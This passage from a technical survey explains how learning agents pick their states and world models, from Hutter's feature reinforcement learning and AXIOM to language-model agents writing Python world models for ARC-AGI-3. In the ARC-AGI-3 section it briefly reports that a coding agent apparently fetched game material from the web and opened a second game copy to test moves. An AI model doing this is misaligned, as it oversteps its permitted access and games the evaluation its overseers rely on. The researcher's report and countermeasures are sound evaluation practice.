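Hutter acknowledges that the formula is not an ordinary description length, which measures a code from which a reader can reconstruct the data. The formula discards the observations and counts bits for the states that Φ produces. He suggests that this probably penalises large sets of states too heavily, and proposes a second formula that adds up the probabilities of all possible state sequences and codes only the rewards. Whether that formula is the right criterion remained an open question.

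### Searching for a good map

The program also needs a way to find maps to score. Hutter suggests starting with some map and repeatedly splitting one state into two or merging two into one. The program keeps changes that improve the score and occasionally accepts one that worsens it, to avoid getting stuck. Hutter calls proposing good maps the most challenging task and lists it among the major open problems.

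Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) built the first working version in *Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice*. They searched only context trees, which look back a variable number of steps. Such a tree may need only the latest observation in one situation but the previous action and observation in another. Even with just two actions and two possible observations, there are 5 trees that look back one step, 677 that look back up to two, and about 210 billion that look back up to three.

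The agent began by taking 5,000 random actions. It then ran ten searches in parallel, some more likely than others to accept a worse tree, and sometimes swapped trees between them. After choosing a tree, it used standard methods to learn which action was best in each state.

Nguyen and colleagues also changed the cost function by giving the states a weight of 0.1 and the rewards a weight of 0.9, and by cutting the penalty for recording frequencies to a tenth. They explain that the full penalty can hide the best map when data are limited, and that the weights stop mattering when there are enough data. They used the same settings in all their tests, without fine-tuning.

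An agent needs memory to do well in one test, where a tiger waits behind one of two doors and gold behind the other. Opening the door with the gold earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. After listening once, the agent would lose 6.5 points on average by opening the door that seems safe. If it listens twice and hears the same thing both times, it is 97% likely to be right and would gain 6.7 points on average by opening that door. The agent found a tree with 39 states and learned to listen twice, listen a third time if the first two results disagreed, and then open the door that most of the results suggested was safe.

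The other tests were a 4 by 4 grid with uninformative observations, a maze in which several cells looked alike, and a simplified form of poker. The agent's trees for these had 34, 43 and 89 states. Overall, the agent did better than U-tree and Active-LZ, two older methods that also learn from short histories, although U-tree matched it on the grid and eventually caught up on the tiger problem. It performed about as well as MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI that averages over many context trees instead of choosing one, and took minutes instead of hours.

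These results show that an agent can choose its own states, but only under favourable conditions. Its observations were already a small set of distinct symbols, and Nguyen and colleagues describe the problems as needing only short-term memory. Designers had also chosen the family of trees. An agent with a camera would first need to turn images into symbols.

### States made of predictions

Another approach, the predictive state representation, defines the state as a list of probabilities for what the agent would observe after possible future actions. For the box, one entry might be the probability that channel 1 will read 0.6 if the agent presses the second button.

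With the repeating light, the agent could predict the next two bits.

| Last two bits | Is the next bit 1? | Is the one after that 1? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 0, 1 | Yes | No |
| 1, 1 | No | No |
| 1, 0 | No | Yes |

The two answers together distinguish all four points in the pattern. The first answer alone would not distinguish the point after 0, 0 from the point after 0, 1, since the next bit is 1 in both cases.

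This approach appeals to researchers because every part of the state refers to something the agent can check. The agent could account for a hidden brake on the cart by expecting less movement after a press, without a separate variable for the brake. But someone still has to choose which of infinitely many predictions to include in the list. In 2009, Hutter wrote that proper learning algorithms for these representations had yet to be developed, and Nguyen and colleagues found it more practical to learn directly from short histories.

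### A model that adds its own parts

Choosing states by splitting and merging works for a few symbols, but a video game can contain many objects that move in different ways. *AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele, Tschantz and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that uses no neural networks. It learns simple games from pixels and adds parts to its model as it plays.

AXIOM consists of four mixture models. A mixture model assumes that data come from several groups, called components, and works out which component each item belongs to.

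| Mixture model | What it sorts | What a component represents |
|---|---|---|
| Slot | Pixels, by colour and location | One object |
| Identity | Objects, by colour and size | A type of object |
| Transition | Movements between frames | One way of moving, such as falling |
| Recurrent | An object's situation, together with the action and reward | A kind of event, such as a ball reaching a paddle |

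If AXIOM watched the box through a camera, the slot model would group the cart's pixels into one object, and the identity model would assign the cart a type. The transition model might learn three ways of moving: a tenth of the track to the left, a tenth to the right, and staying still. Each is a linear rule of the form

next x = D x + b

where x is a list of the object's properties, and D and b are numbers that belong to that way of moving. The recurrent model would learn when each rule applies. Pressing the second button usually moves the cart right, for example, but has no effect when the cart is next to the right wall. No single linear rule could describe the walls, but a set of them can. All objects share the same set, so a second cart could reuse what AXIOM had learned from the first.

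### When to add a component and when to merge two

AXIOM uses the same test to expand all four models. When a new item y arrives, each existing component gets a score, which is the logarithm of the probability density it gives to y. AXIOM compares the best score with a threshold,

τ = ln p₀(y) + ln α

where p₀(y) is the density that an empty component would give to y, and α is a number chosen by the designers. If the best score reaches τ, AXIOM assigns y to that component. If not, it creates a new one, unless it has reached the maximum number.

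In a simplified case, one motion component predicts that the cart will move 0.1 of the track, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Suppose p₀ is 1 for any movement of up to half the track and α is 0.1, so the threshold is −2.3. A movement of 0.11 scores 3.2, so AXIOM assigns it to the existing component. If a worn wheel halves the cart's step to 0.05, the score is −8.8, so AXIOM adds a new motion component. The old one stays unchanged because AXIOM never adjusts a motion component after creating it.

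The number α comes from a stick-breaking prior, an assumption about how the data divide among components. The prior treats the data as a stick broken into pieces, where the length of each piece is one component's share. The last piece is reserved for components that don't exist yet. AXIOM uses a "truncated" version, which limits the number of pieces. A larger α raises the threshold and makes new components more likely.

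Adding components lets AXIOM learn from a single event, but that event may have been a special case. If a ball hits the bottom of the screen in three places and the player loses a point each time, the recurrent model may store these as three separate events. Every 500 frames, AXIOM therefore tries merging pairs of similar components in this model. It generates artificial data from its own model and checks how well the merged version predicts the reward and the next way of moving. It keeps the merger if the predictive score, which also takes complexity into account, doesn't get worse. AXIOM can then learn that the player loses a point wherever the ball hits the bottom edge, even in places where it has never landed.

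### Ten games with 10,000 steps each

Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on ten games they created for the purpose, with ten runs per game. They compared it with DreamerV3 and with BBF, an agent that learns quickly from pixels without a world model. The table gives the average total reward after 10,000 steps. The last three columns are for altered versions of AXIOM.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | Fixed distance | No merging | No information bonus |
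|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −76 | −87 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 34 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −18 | −34 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −22 | −67 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 234 | 165 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 209 | 141 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 189 | 45 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 231 | 48 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 192 | 197 | 181 |
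| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −38 | −45 | −43 |

AXIOM had a higher average than both rivals in six games and tied with the better one in two. It came last on Cross and Drive, although Heins and colleagues, who reported these figures, write that it was better or on par in every game. Its lead on Impact is small compared with the variation between runs, but the differences on Gold and Hunt are much larger than that variation.

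AXIOM's models were also much smaller, with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, versus 420 million for this version of DreamerV3. Updating the model took AXIOM 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 221 for DreamerV3 and 135 for BBF, but planning added 252 to 534 milliseconds.

Merging mattered most on Gold and Hunt, where the score fell by about three quarters without it. These games require the agent to apply what it has learned in one place to others. On Cross, AXIOM did better without merging. Heins and colleagues explain that early merging lowers the agent's estimate of how much it has left to learn, so it explores less.

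The information bonus rewards plans that would teach AXIOM something about its recurrent model. Removing it raised the average score in eight games, but the gain was clearly larger than the variation between runs only on Cross and Drive. The bonus helped on Bounce, but in some games it led the agent into informative situations where it lost points.

In the standard version, the recurrent model receives the exact distance between an object and its nearest neighbour and learns when the two affect each other. The "fixed distance" version leaves less to learn, because people set the distance at which objects affect each other in each game. It did better than the standard version in nine games and almost equally well in the tenth. A little human knowledge about each game therefore helped more than having the agent learn this in 10,000 steps.

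The games suited AXIOM's assumptions because they contain single-coloured shapes that mostly move along continuous paths and only occasionally interact. The rivals improved with more training in the games where they had looked no better than random after 10,000 steps. The results are good evidence that suitable assumptions about objects speed up early learning, but weaker evidence of how well AXIOM would handle ordinary video.

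In another test, the researchers changed every object's colour or shape halfway through a game. AXIOM coped with new shapes, but it treated recoloured objects as new types and had to relearn how they behaved. Its score dropped slightly and then recovered. When the researchers set it to ignore colour when identifying objects after the change, it could reuse what it had already learned.

### What AXIOM's designers had already chosen

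AXIOM chooses how many objects, types, ways of moving and kinds of event its model contains, but its designers chose what each of these can be. Every object has ten numbers, and AXIOM cannot add more: two for position, three for colour, two for velocity, two for width and height, and one that counts how long the object has been out of sight. None of these is an angle, so a bar leaning left and one leaning equally far right would have the same description if their centres and colours matched. Angles are among the most important variables for the swinging arms of a double pendulum.

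The designers also decided that each way of moving is linear, that an object interacts only with its nearest neighbour within a certain radius, and that each of the four models has a maximum number of components. Some assumptions are very specific, such as the 1% chance that an object on the screen disappears in each frame.

Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they engineered these assumptions. They want future versions of the agent to infer them from data, which they consider necessary for more complex games such as Minecraft. AXIOM therefore chooses how many parts its model has, but within a model family that people designed in detail. It can change its structure more freely than DreamerV3 can, but it has less freedom to learn its own features.

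### Finding variables and mechanisms together

AXIOM starts with a fixed set of properties and learns how they change. Dreamer 4 and the robot version of V-JEPA 2 first learn features from video, then learn how those features change. In their proposal for Mechanistic World Models, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue that an agent has to find its variables together with its mechanisms, the rules for how the variables affect one another.

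The box shows why the two choices depend on each other. Suppose the light reading is the square of the cart's position. An agent could use either quantity as its variable, since each one determines the other. If it uses position, pressing the second button adds 0.1 everywhere except near the wall. If it uses the light reading, the same press adds 0.05 when the cart starts at 0.2 and 0.17 when it starts at 0.8, so the agent needs a more complicated rule or several linear ones. Position is the better choice only because it allows a simpler mechanism.

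The model also depends on the choice of variables, since an agent can't look for the rule "add 0.1" until it has a variable to which the rule applies. Hutter's cost function addresses this by scoring each map by the model that results from it, so a state is worth including if it makes transitions and rewards easier to describe. DreamerV3 similarly trains its encoder to produce features that its dynamics predictor can forecast.

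V-JEPA 2 successfully guided a robot arm with a frozen encoder, which is a reason to doubt that joint learning is always necessary. But that encoder produces so many numbers per frame that it can leave the second network with a lot to sort out. The case for joint learning is stronger if the agent needs a few variables and simple rules that still hold when something in its surroundings changes.

Choosing the variables and the mechanism together makes the agent's search harder. With 1,000 candidate sets of variables and 1,000 candidate mechanisms, it has up to a million pairs to test, compared with 2,000 options if it chose each separately. Improving one at a time can also fail. An agent with an accurate rule for the light reading will make worse predictions if it switches to position and keeps the old rule, so it may reject position even though it is the better variable.

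The agent also needs a measure of simplicity, which, as with the universal prior, depends on the language it writes its rules in. If the language provides squares and square roots as basic operations, the rule for the light reading is only slightly longer than the rule for position, and the agent may need much more data before the difference in length matters.

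## Writing the model as a program

The language an agent writes its rules in also determines which rules it can write. AXIOM can describe a movement only as a linear rule on an object's ten numbers. An agent that writes its models in Python, a general-purpose programming language, can express any rule a computer can carry out. A program can keep a counter, record that a door is unlocked, apply the same rule to any number of objects or search a map. Python programs can also express most of the models from earlier sections, since linear functions, context trees and trained networks can all be written as programs.

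An agent that chooses its program also chooses its features and its state. One program for the box might store only the cart's position, another might store the last two readings of every channel, and a third might store a list of objects with their colours.

Finding a good program is difficult. Unlike a neural network, a program rarely improves through many small adjustments, because even one small change can break it or alter everything it predicts. Trying programs one by one takes too long, since an alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10²⁷ different lines of 16 characters. Researchers therefore used to restrict the search to small, special-purpose languages. Large language models have made it practical to search for programs in Python, because they were trained on a great deal of code and can often generate a promising program from a few observations.

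### Propose, replay, revise

Most of the recent systems use some version of the following loop.

1. The language model proposes a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state.
2. The system replays the recorded history by running the program on every past action.
3. It compares each prediction with what actually happened and lists the mismatches.
4. The language model revises the program to remove the mismatches, and the system replays the history again.
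5. The language model simplifies the program by replacing special cases with shared rules, and the system checks that the new version still fits.
6. The agent searches the program for a sequence of actions that leads to its goal, and carries it out until a prediction fails.

Replaying and planning happen inside the program, so they use up computing time but no actions in the real world.

To illustrate the loop with the box, suppose the agent has already found the position feature and measures it in tenths of the track, so the left wall is at 0 and the right wall is at 10. Its log contains five transitions.

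| Transition | Position before | Button | Position after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Second | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | First | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | First | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | Second | 9 |
| 5 | 9 | Second | 10 |

The agent starts by proposing that the second button adds 1 and the first button subtracts 1. The replay finds one mismatch, in transition 1, where the program predicts 11 and the log has 10. The agent could repair this by making an exception for the first transition, perhaps because the motor was slow to start:

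```
def next_position(x, button, step):
    if step == 1:
        return x
    return x + 1 if button == "second" else x - 1
```

Or it could use one rule for every transition, which keeps the cart between two walls:

```
def next_position(x, button, step):
    move = 1 if button == "second" else -1
    return max(0, min(10, x + move))
```

Both programs fit all five transitions. The cart is now at 10. If the agent presses the first button, both programs predict 9, so the result can't distinguish them. If it presses the second button, the program with the exception predicts 11 and the program with the walls predicts 10. The agent presses the second button and the cart stays at 10, so it can discard the program with the exception.

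A preference for simple programs would have led to the same choice without the test, but it can also mislead the agent, because a program can match everything the agent has seen and still be wrong. Suppose the agent shortens the last line to `min(10, x + move)`, which removes the left wall. This simpler program still fits all six transitions, since none of them tests that wall. To discover the error, the agent would have to press the first button ten times to reach the wall, and then once more.

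### From logic programs to language models

The Apperception Engine, which Richard Evans and colleagues at DeepMind developed around 2020, searched for programs without a language model. It took a short sequence of sensor readings and looked for a small set of logical if-then rules that would generate the sequence. The rules could refer to objects and properties that did not appear in the readings. Evans and colleagues also required the rules to form a unified whole, an idea they took from Kant, so that, for example, every object was connected to the others. A single short example was enough for the engine to find rules for simple rhythms and for the number and letter puzzles in intelligence tests. But the search became much harder as the rules grew longer, and the engine did not choose actions.

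Two systems from 2024 used language models to write the programs instead. In WorldCoder, by Tang, Key and Ellis, an agent acts, records what happens, and has the language model repair its Python program when the program contradicts the record. Code World Models, by Dainese and colleagues, combines a language model with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many sequences of choices and spends more effort on the promising ones. Both systems plan with the finished program.

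These systems automated the writing of the model's rules more than the choice of its features. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) point out in *OPINE-World* that WorldCoder relies on people to supply the symbols it uses to describe a scene, and that this fails when nobody knows the right symbols or the goal beforehand.

### One episode without a goal

Another limitation of exact replay is that it works only in a world without chance. The box's readings contain some noise, so a program that predicted exact values would almost always be wrong. In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) present OneLife, a system that learns programs that include probabilities. They tested it on their own version of Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers wood, makes tools and meets zombies that move partly at random. The agent plays a single episode with no reward from the game, and its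 only instruction is to discover as much as possible about how the game works.

OneLife then goes through the recording and has a language model write a small "law" for every change. Each law has a precondition, which determines when it applies, and an effect, which gives probabilities for the new value of some quantity, such as a zombie's position. Many of these laws are wrong, so OneLife also fits a weight θ for each one, choosing the weights that make the recorded events most probable. The combined prediction for a quantity o is

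p(o = v) ∝ Π φᵢ(v)^θᵢ

where φᵢ(v) is the probability that law i gives to the value v. The product runs over the laws that currently apply and make a prediction about o.

Suppose the only applicable law gives an 80% chance that a zombie steps towards the player and a 20% chance that it steps away. With a weight of 1, the prediction stays at 80%. A weight of 0.5 lowers it to 67%, and a weight of 0 lowers it to 50%, so the law has no influence. Each event affects only the weights of laws that made a prediction about it. A surprising move by a zombie therefore does not change the model's predictions about making a pickaxe.

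In their main test, Khan and colleagues mixed the game's real next state with states that break its rules, for a total of 7 to 11 candidates. OneLife ranked the real state first in 18.7% of cases, compared with 8.5% for random guessing. WorldCoder, which assumes a world without chance, never ranked it first. A version that fitted weights the way PoE-World does, an earlier system that also combines many small programs, ranked the real state first in 10.8% of cases. OneLife also beat this version in 16 of 23 scenarios. In three further tests, OneLife correctly predicted the better of two plans, such as making a sword before fighting the zombies.

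OneLife's model is still rough, since it misses the real state more than four times out of five. The system also had more help than "unguided" suggests. A language model controlled the player, because a player acting at random would have died too early, and the researchers told the language model what to expect from this kind of game, including enemies and tools. They also gave the system the game's complete state as a list of objects and their properties, so it had to find the rules but not the objects.

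### A coding agent that starts from the screen

In 2026, several researchers tried the loop on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has to work out what its actions do and how to win each level. The efficiency score compares the number of actions it takes with a human baseline, so actions spent on experiments count against it.

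*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes one of these attempts, from May. The agent is Codex, an OpenAI program in which a language model can edit files and run code. Rodionov gave it a folder with nearly empty files for the rules of the game, for converting between the model's state and the screen, and for planning. Ready-made helper programs replay every recorded attempt and report where the screen predicted by the model differs from the real one. Another helper carries out a plan one action at a time and stops as soon as a prediction fails. A simple control program with no information about any particular game repeatedly prompts the agent to simplify its model.

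The agent fully solved 15 of the 25 public games using the language model GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, with a mean efficiency score of 58.12%. With the older GPT-5.4, it solved eight games and scored 41.29%. Rodionov ran each game only once. Seven of the GPT-5.5 runs ended early because of technical problems or usage limits, and he counted those at the score they had reached.

The results also varied a lot between runs. On one game, the agent scored 100% with GPT-5.4 but 57.8% with GPT-5.5. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes settles on a wrong model too early and keeps refining it instead of considering alternatives.

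An agent with this much freedom may also get information from outside the game it is playing. In one earlier run, the agent appears to have downloaded material about the game from the web. In another, it appears to have opened a second copy of the game, where it could try moves without making them in the first. Rodionov discarded the results from those versions, cut off general internet access, blocked second copies and removed the games' names from everything the agent could see.

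### Which parts of the loop help?

The May agent combined an executable model, simplification and replay, so its score could not show which of them mattered. In July, Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four variants of a simpler agent:

- The textual variant had to keep a written description of the game's rules.
- The executable variant also had to maintain a program for the rules and for planning, which it could organise as it liked.
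- The simplification variant added regular prompts to simplify the program.
- The verification variant added a fixed set of functions, templates and checking programs, and had to reproduce every recorded screen exactly, apart from animations.

All four could write and run code at any time, but the textual variant did not have to maintain a program as its model of the game.

Rodionov tested each variant with two language models at two levels of reasoning effort, once on each of the 25 public games. The table gives the mean efficiency score, with the cost in brackets. The cost is in millions of tokens, weighted by their relative prices. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

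| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 (81) | 33.54 (66) | 30.60 (127) | 39.16 (148) |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 (98) | 44.72 (104) | 53.10 (177) | 53.72 (204) |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 (63) | 51.16 (54) | 58.35 (138) | 65.64 (205) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 (68) | 69.70 (74) | 73.09 (163) | 74.78 (222) |

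Requiring an executable model raised the score by about four points in one setting and lowered it in the other three, by as much as 7.7 points. Rodionov explains the GPT-5.5 results by arguing that maintaining the program took effort away from solving the game.

Simplification improved on the executable variant in three settings but not with GPT-5.4 at high effort, the weakest combination. An agent whose model is not yet stable may damage it by repeatedly rewriting it.

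The verification variant came first in all four settings. If the four variants were equally good, the chance of this would be about 1 in 256, so it is probably not luck. But its lead over the simplification variant ranged from 0.6 to 8.6 points, and it cost 1.8 to 3.3 times as much as the textual variant. It also differed from the simplification variant in several ways, so its advantage may come as much from the templates or the fixed functions as from the replay.

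The language model and the effort level often affected the score more than the variant did. The average score across the four variants rose from 34.4 with GPT-5.4 at high effort to 72.5 with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort. With the same model and effort level, the best and worst variants were 5 to 14.5 points apart.

A single bad run could also shift an average by more than some of these gaps. With GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, the verification variant scored 4.76 on a game where it had scored 47.62, 85.93 and 100 in the other settings. A score of 100 would have raised its average by almost four points, more than twice its lead over the simplification variant.

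### When a written description is enough

Rodionov then compared the textual and verification variants when both ran on a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. He had updated the software around the agent by then, so these results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

| Effort | Variant | Score | Unsolved levels | Actions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra high | Textual | 92.34 | 5 | – | 32 |
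| Extra high | Verification | 98.97 | 0 | 8,347 | 91 |
| Maximum | Textual | 95.97 | 0 | 10,111 | 31 |
| Maximum | Verification | 98.77 | 0 | 7,758 | 103 |

At maximum effort, the textual variant completed all 183 levels with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline of 17,135, although it was not required to write a program, simplify it or check it. Rodionov concludes that none of the three requirements was necessary for this model on these games. With verification, the agent still scored higher and completed every level at a lower effort setting, at about three times the cost.

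Rodionov limits this conclusion to the public games, which the benchmark's creators describe as an easier demonstration set. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol after these games became public, so the model may have seen information about them in training. Removing the names makes it harder for the model to recall what it knows, but it could still recognise a game from the screen. The private games would be a better test, but Rodionov had no access to them.

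### Leaving the decision to the agent

Rodionov's study measured the effect of requiring a program, while *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) compared four policies for deciding when to build one. It tested them on the same 25 games with the language model Claude Opus 4.8, again with one run per game. Under two of the policies, a separate "builder" agent writes the program and the acting agent uses it.

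| Who builds the program, and when | Score | Screen changes predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 79.07 | – |
| The acting agent, when it wants to | 85.36 | 13.9% |
| The builder, when the acting agent asks | 88.49 | 16.2% |
| The builder, whenever a check fails | 83.07 | 88.1% |

The right-hand column tests the program that existed before each action. Automatic repair produced by far the most accurate programs, but two policies with much less accurate ones scored higher. This comparison is incomplete, because under automatic repair a working program was available for only 52% of actions. The differences between the three policies that use programs could also depend on which games were selected. The advantage of asking a builder over having no program is more robust, and it remained when Lehmann and colleagues removed any one game.

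Accuracy and score don't match partly because a program can get the movements right and the goal wrong. In a game with a gripper and coloured blocks, the builder repeatedly reported that its program reproduced everything the agent had seen. But the agent had never completed a level, so it had no example of winning. It guessed one goal after another from the pictures at the edge of the screen, planned how to reach each one, and used 314 actions without completing a level.

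Planning can also reveal a mistake that replay misses. In a game with pistons, the agent, this time using GPT-5.6 Sol, had assumed that every piston extends downwards. A search of all 6,888 states reachable in the program found no way to win. The agent then proposed that pistons extend away from the surface they are attached to, so one on the floor would push upwards. The first action of its new plan showed that the floor piston did point upwards, and the twelfth confirmed that it could carry a piece. The agent finished the level in 45 actions, compared with a human baseline of 132.

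The policy of asking a builder completed all 25 games and scored 100 with either GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. These games are also public, and Lehmann and colleagues don't separate the language models' prior knowledge from what the models learned while playing.

### Keeping track of what the program cannot explain

A Python program of this kind makes one definite prediction for every action, so it is poorly suited to recording uncertainty. Courtis and colleagues extended WorldCoder with plain-language notes, which can include tentative ideas such as "the colour may matter here", and a table that counts what happened to each type of object after each action.

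For every entry in the table, OPINE-World can calculate an uncertainty,

1 − s / (n + 1)

where n is the number of observations and s is how often the most common result occurred. Suppose the agent has pressed the box's second button ten times, and the cart moved six times and stayed still four times. The uncertainty is 1 − 6/11, or 0.45. If the agent divides these cases by whether the cart was at the right wall, it gets six movements out of six and four failures out of four, with uncertainties of 0.14 and 0.20. This resembles the way QLAP found its thresholds. Since OPINE-World assumes that nothing happens by chance, a mixed result means that the model is missing something, and the agent can choose actions that might reveal it.

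With Claude Opus 4.8, OPINE-World solved 20 of the 25 games and scored 78.4. Without the table of counts, it solved 12 and scored 58.2. The table helped most in games where, without it, the agent kept repeating familiar actions and never discovered a mechanism it needed.

Courtis and colleagues also compare their result with Opus 4.8's score of 1.5 without such a system. Most of the gain over that score probably doesn't come from modelling the game as a program. Lehmann and colleagues' agent scored 79.07 with the same language model and no executable world model, although at a higher effort setting. It did have a searchable record of everything that had happened, a place for notes and the ability to run code.

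### How much of the model family the agent chose

"Any Python program" is a very broad family on paper, but most of these systems narrow it before the agent starts.

| System | What the designers fixed | What the system chose |
|---|---|---|
| OneLife | Objects and their properties; laws with a precondition and an effect | The content of the laws |
| OPINE-World | A state made of objects with types and properties | Which objects, types and rules there are |
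| Rodionov's verification variant | Functions for the rules, the starting state, the screen and planning | The state and rules inside those functions |
| Tycho | Functions for the starting state, the rules, the screen and the outcome | Any kind of state, and in some policies whether to build a model |
| Rodionov's executable variant | That a program must exist | The state, the functions and the organisation |

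Such restrictions can help or hurt. In Rodionov's comparison, the variant with both fixed functions and the checking programs did best. In a case study on one game, Courtis and colleagues required every rule to belong to a particular type of object. The resulting programs were the least accurate in new situations, because many effects in that game involve several objects.

Within these limits, the agents chose different kinds of model for different games without being told which would suit which. In Lehmann and colleagues' runs, one program represented a painting game as a canvas with movable droppers, another reduced a maze to a graph of 9 by 13 rooms, and a third treated a game about symbols as a set of translation rules. By the run-time reading of "without prescription" from the first section, this is a real choice of features, state and model structure, which AXIOM could not have made.

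People also shaped the harnesses by testing them on some of the same games. Rodionov developed his first agent mostly on one public game, and Lehmann and colleagues used five. Both kept game-specific solutions out of their software, but they could still see which general tools seemed to help.

The largest human contribution is probably the language model itself. It starts with programs that resemble code and descriptions people have written, which often involve players, keys, doors and walls, instead of searching all Python programs evenly. On the box, such an agent would probably include the left wall in its program without ever visiting it, because the tracks people write about usually end on both sides. That guess would be right and would save eleven button presses, but the five transitions in the log do not support it.

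The same knowledge can also mislead an agent. Rodionov cites an analysis by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, of 160 recorded attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In some of them, the agent mistook the game for a familiar one and applied the familiar game's rules. An agent can rewrite its program once it notices such a mistake, but to notice it, the agent has to take an action whose result the program predicts incorrectly.

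## Choosing what to observe and try

An agent can correct its model only with evidence from situations it has visited. If the cart never left the middle of the track, the linear rule would fit all of the agent's data, which would give no sign that the walls were missing from its model. Earlier theorems showed how acting can determine which of several models is right, but the agent still has to choose actions that distinguish them.

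The simplest policy is to press buttons at random, which works well in a small box. A cart that starts in the middle, five steps from each wall, reaches one of them after 25 random presses on average. But this number grows with the square of the distance. If each press moved the cart a thousandth of the track, the agent would need 250,000 random presses on average, whereas moving straight to a wall would take 500. An agent with a task can use the reward to guide its choices, as DreamerV3 did in Minecraft, but an agent without one needs another rule for choosing actions.

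### Three rules for an agent without a task

Suppose an agent can switch between several activities. In each one, it tries something and guesses whether a certain result will follow. Let E(k) be the share of its recent guesses in activity k that were wrong.

One rule is to choose the activity with the largest prediction error, E(k), on the reasoning that a surprise reveals a gap in the model.

Another is to seek falling prediction error, or learning progress:

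LP(k) = E_earlier(k) − E_recent(k)

Here the agent ignores how large the error is and looks at how quickly it is shrinking.

An agent can also seek expected information gain. For this it needs several candidate models m, each with a probability p(m) of being right. The gain from trying activity k is

IG(k) = H(o | k) − Σ p(m) H(o | m, k)

where o is the outcome and H is its entropy in bits. H(o | k) measures how uncertain the agent is about the outcome now. The sum measures how uncertain it would still be, on average, if it knew which model was right. The difference is how much the outcome should tell the agent about its models.

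For example, suppose the cart is at the right wall and the agent considers the last section's two programs for the box equally likely. Both programs predict the same result for the first button, so pressing it would yield 0 bits, while pressing the second would yield 1 bit.

Suppose the agent can choose among three activities. The first is pure noise, like guessing coin flips, and the agent's error stays at 0.5. It has mastered the second, where its error stays at 0.02. In the third, its error has fallen from 0.4 to 0.3. To calculate the information gain for the third, suppose the agent has two candidate models. The first gives the result a 90% chance and the second gives it a 10% chance, and the agent is 75% confident in the first. It therefore gives the result a 70% chance, which matches an error of 0.3.

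| Activity | Recent error | Learning progress | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 0.50 | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 bits |
| Mastered | 0.02 | 0 | 0.14 − 0.14 = 0 bits |
| Learnable | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.88 − 0.47 = 0.41 bits |

Given a choice between random noise and an activity it can learn, an agent that seeks prediction error chooses the noise and stays with it, because practice doesn't lower that error. An agent that seeks learning progress or information chooses the learnable activity and moves on once it has mastered it.

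### The noisy television

An agent that seeks prediction error can watch a screen full of static forever, because it can never predict the next picture. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem.

In 1956, the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed valuing an experiment by the information it is expected to provide. Jürgen Schmidhuber applied curiosity to learning agents in the early 1990s. He first rewarded agents for prediction error, but this kept rewarding them for observing unpredictable noise, so he switched to rewarding improvement in their predictions. In 2007, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner used learning progress to guide a robot dog on a play mat, and it moved from simpler activities to harder ones. Mugan's QLAP chooses which actions to practise in a similar way.

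Prediction error became popular again in the 2010s because it is easy to compute with large neural networks. In 2017, Deepak Pathak and colleagues tried to keep irrelevant noise from distracting the agent by measuring the error only on features related to the agent's own actions. An agent could then ignore leaves moving in the wind. But this method fails if the agent can control the noise. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel, which greatly slowed its learning.

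Learning progress is hard to measure reliably because it is the difference between two uncertain error rates. If the agent measures its error on the coin flips over two sets of 100 tries, the error will appear to fall by 0.1 or more about 9% of the time, even though nothing has changed. An agent that seeks progress may also give up too early on an activity whose error stays flat for a long time before it falls.

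Information gain depends on which candidate models the agent considers. If none of them includes the true explanation, the calculation may assign zero value to the experiment that would reveal it. The exact calculation is also impractical for large networks, so Plan2Explore, the agent from the first section that explores with its own objective, trains several forecasters and seeks situations where they disagree. After enough experience of static, the forecasters should stop disagreeing because they all predict the same average picture.

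Recent systems still use versions of these rules. The generator's reward in Cowsik and colleagues' self-play is close to learning progress, and AXIOM's information bonus is a form of expected information gain.

### Thirty hours on an island

Designers choose these rules for the agent. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) instead gave a coding assistant based on a language model control of a body on a simulated island and let it choose what to do, with no task, reward or measure of success.

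Thirteen agents, all using the language model Claude Opus 4.7, spent 30 hours on the island, which has platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The tallest platform is called the Spire. The rock creates new cubes when it strikes with enough force, but nobody told the agents this. Every hour, the island was reset and a new session began. An agent could carry knowledge forward only in text files, mainly a log of events and a file of facts and techniques.

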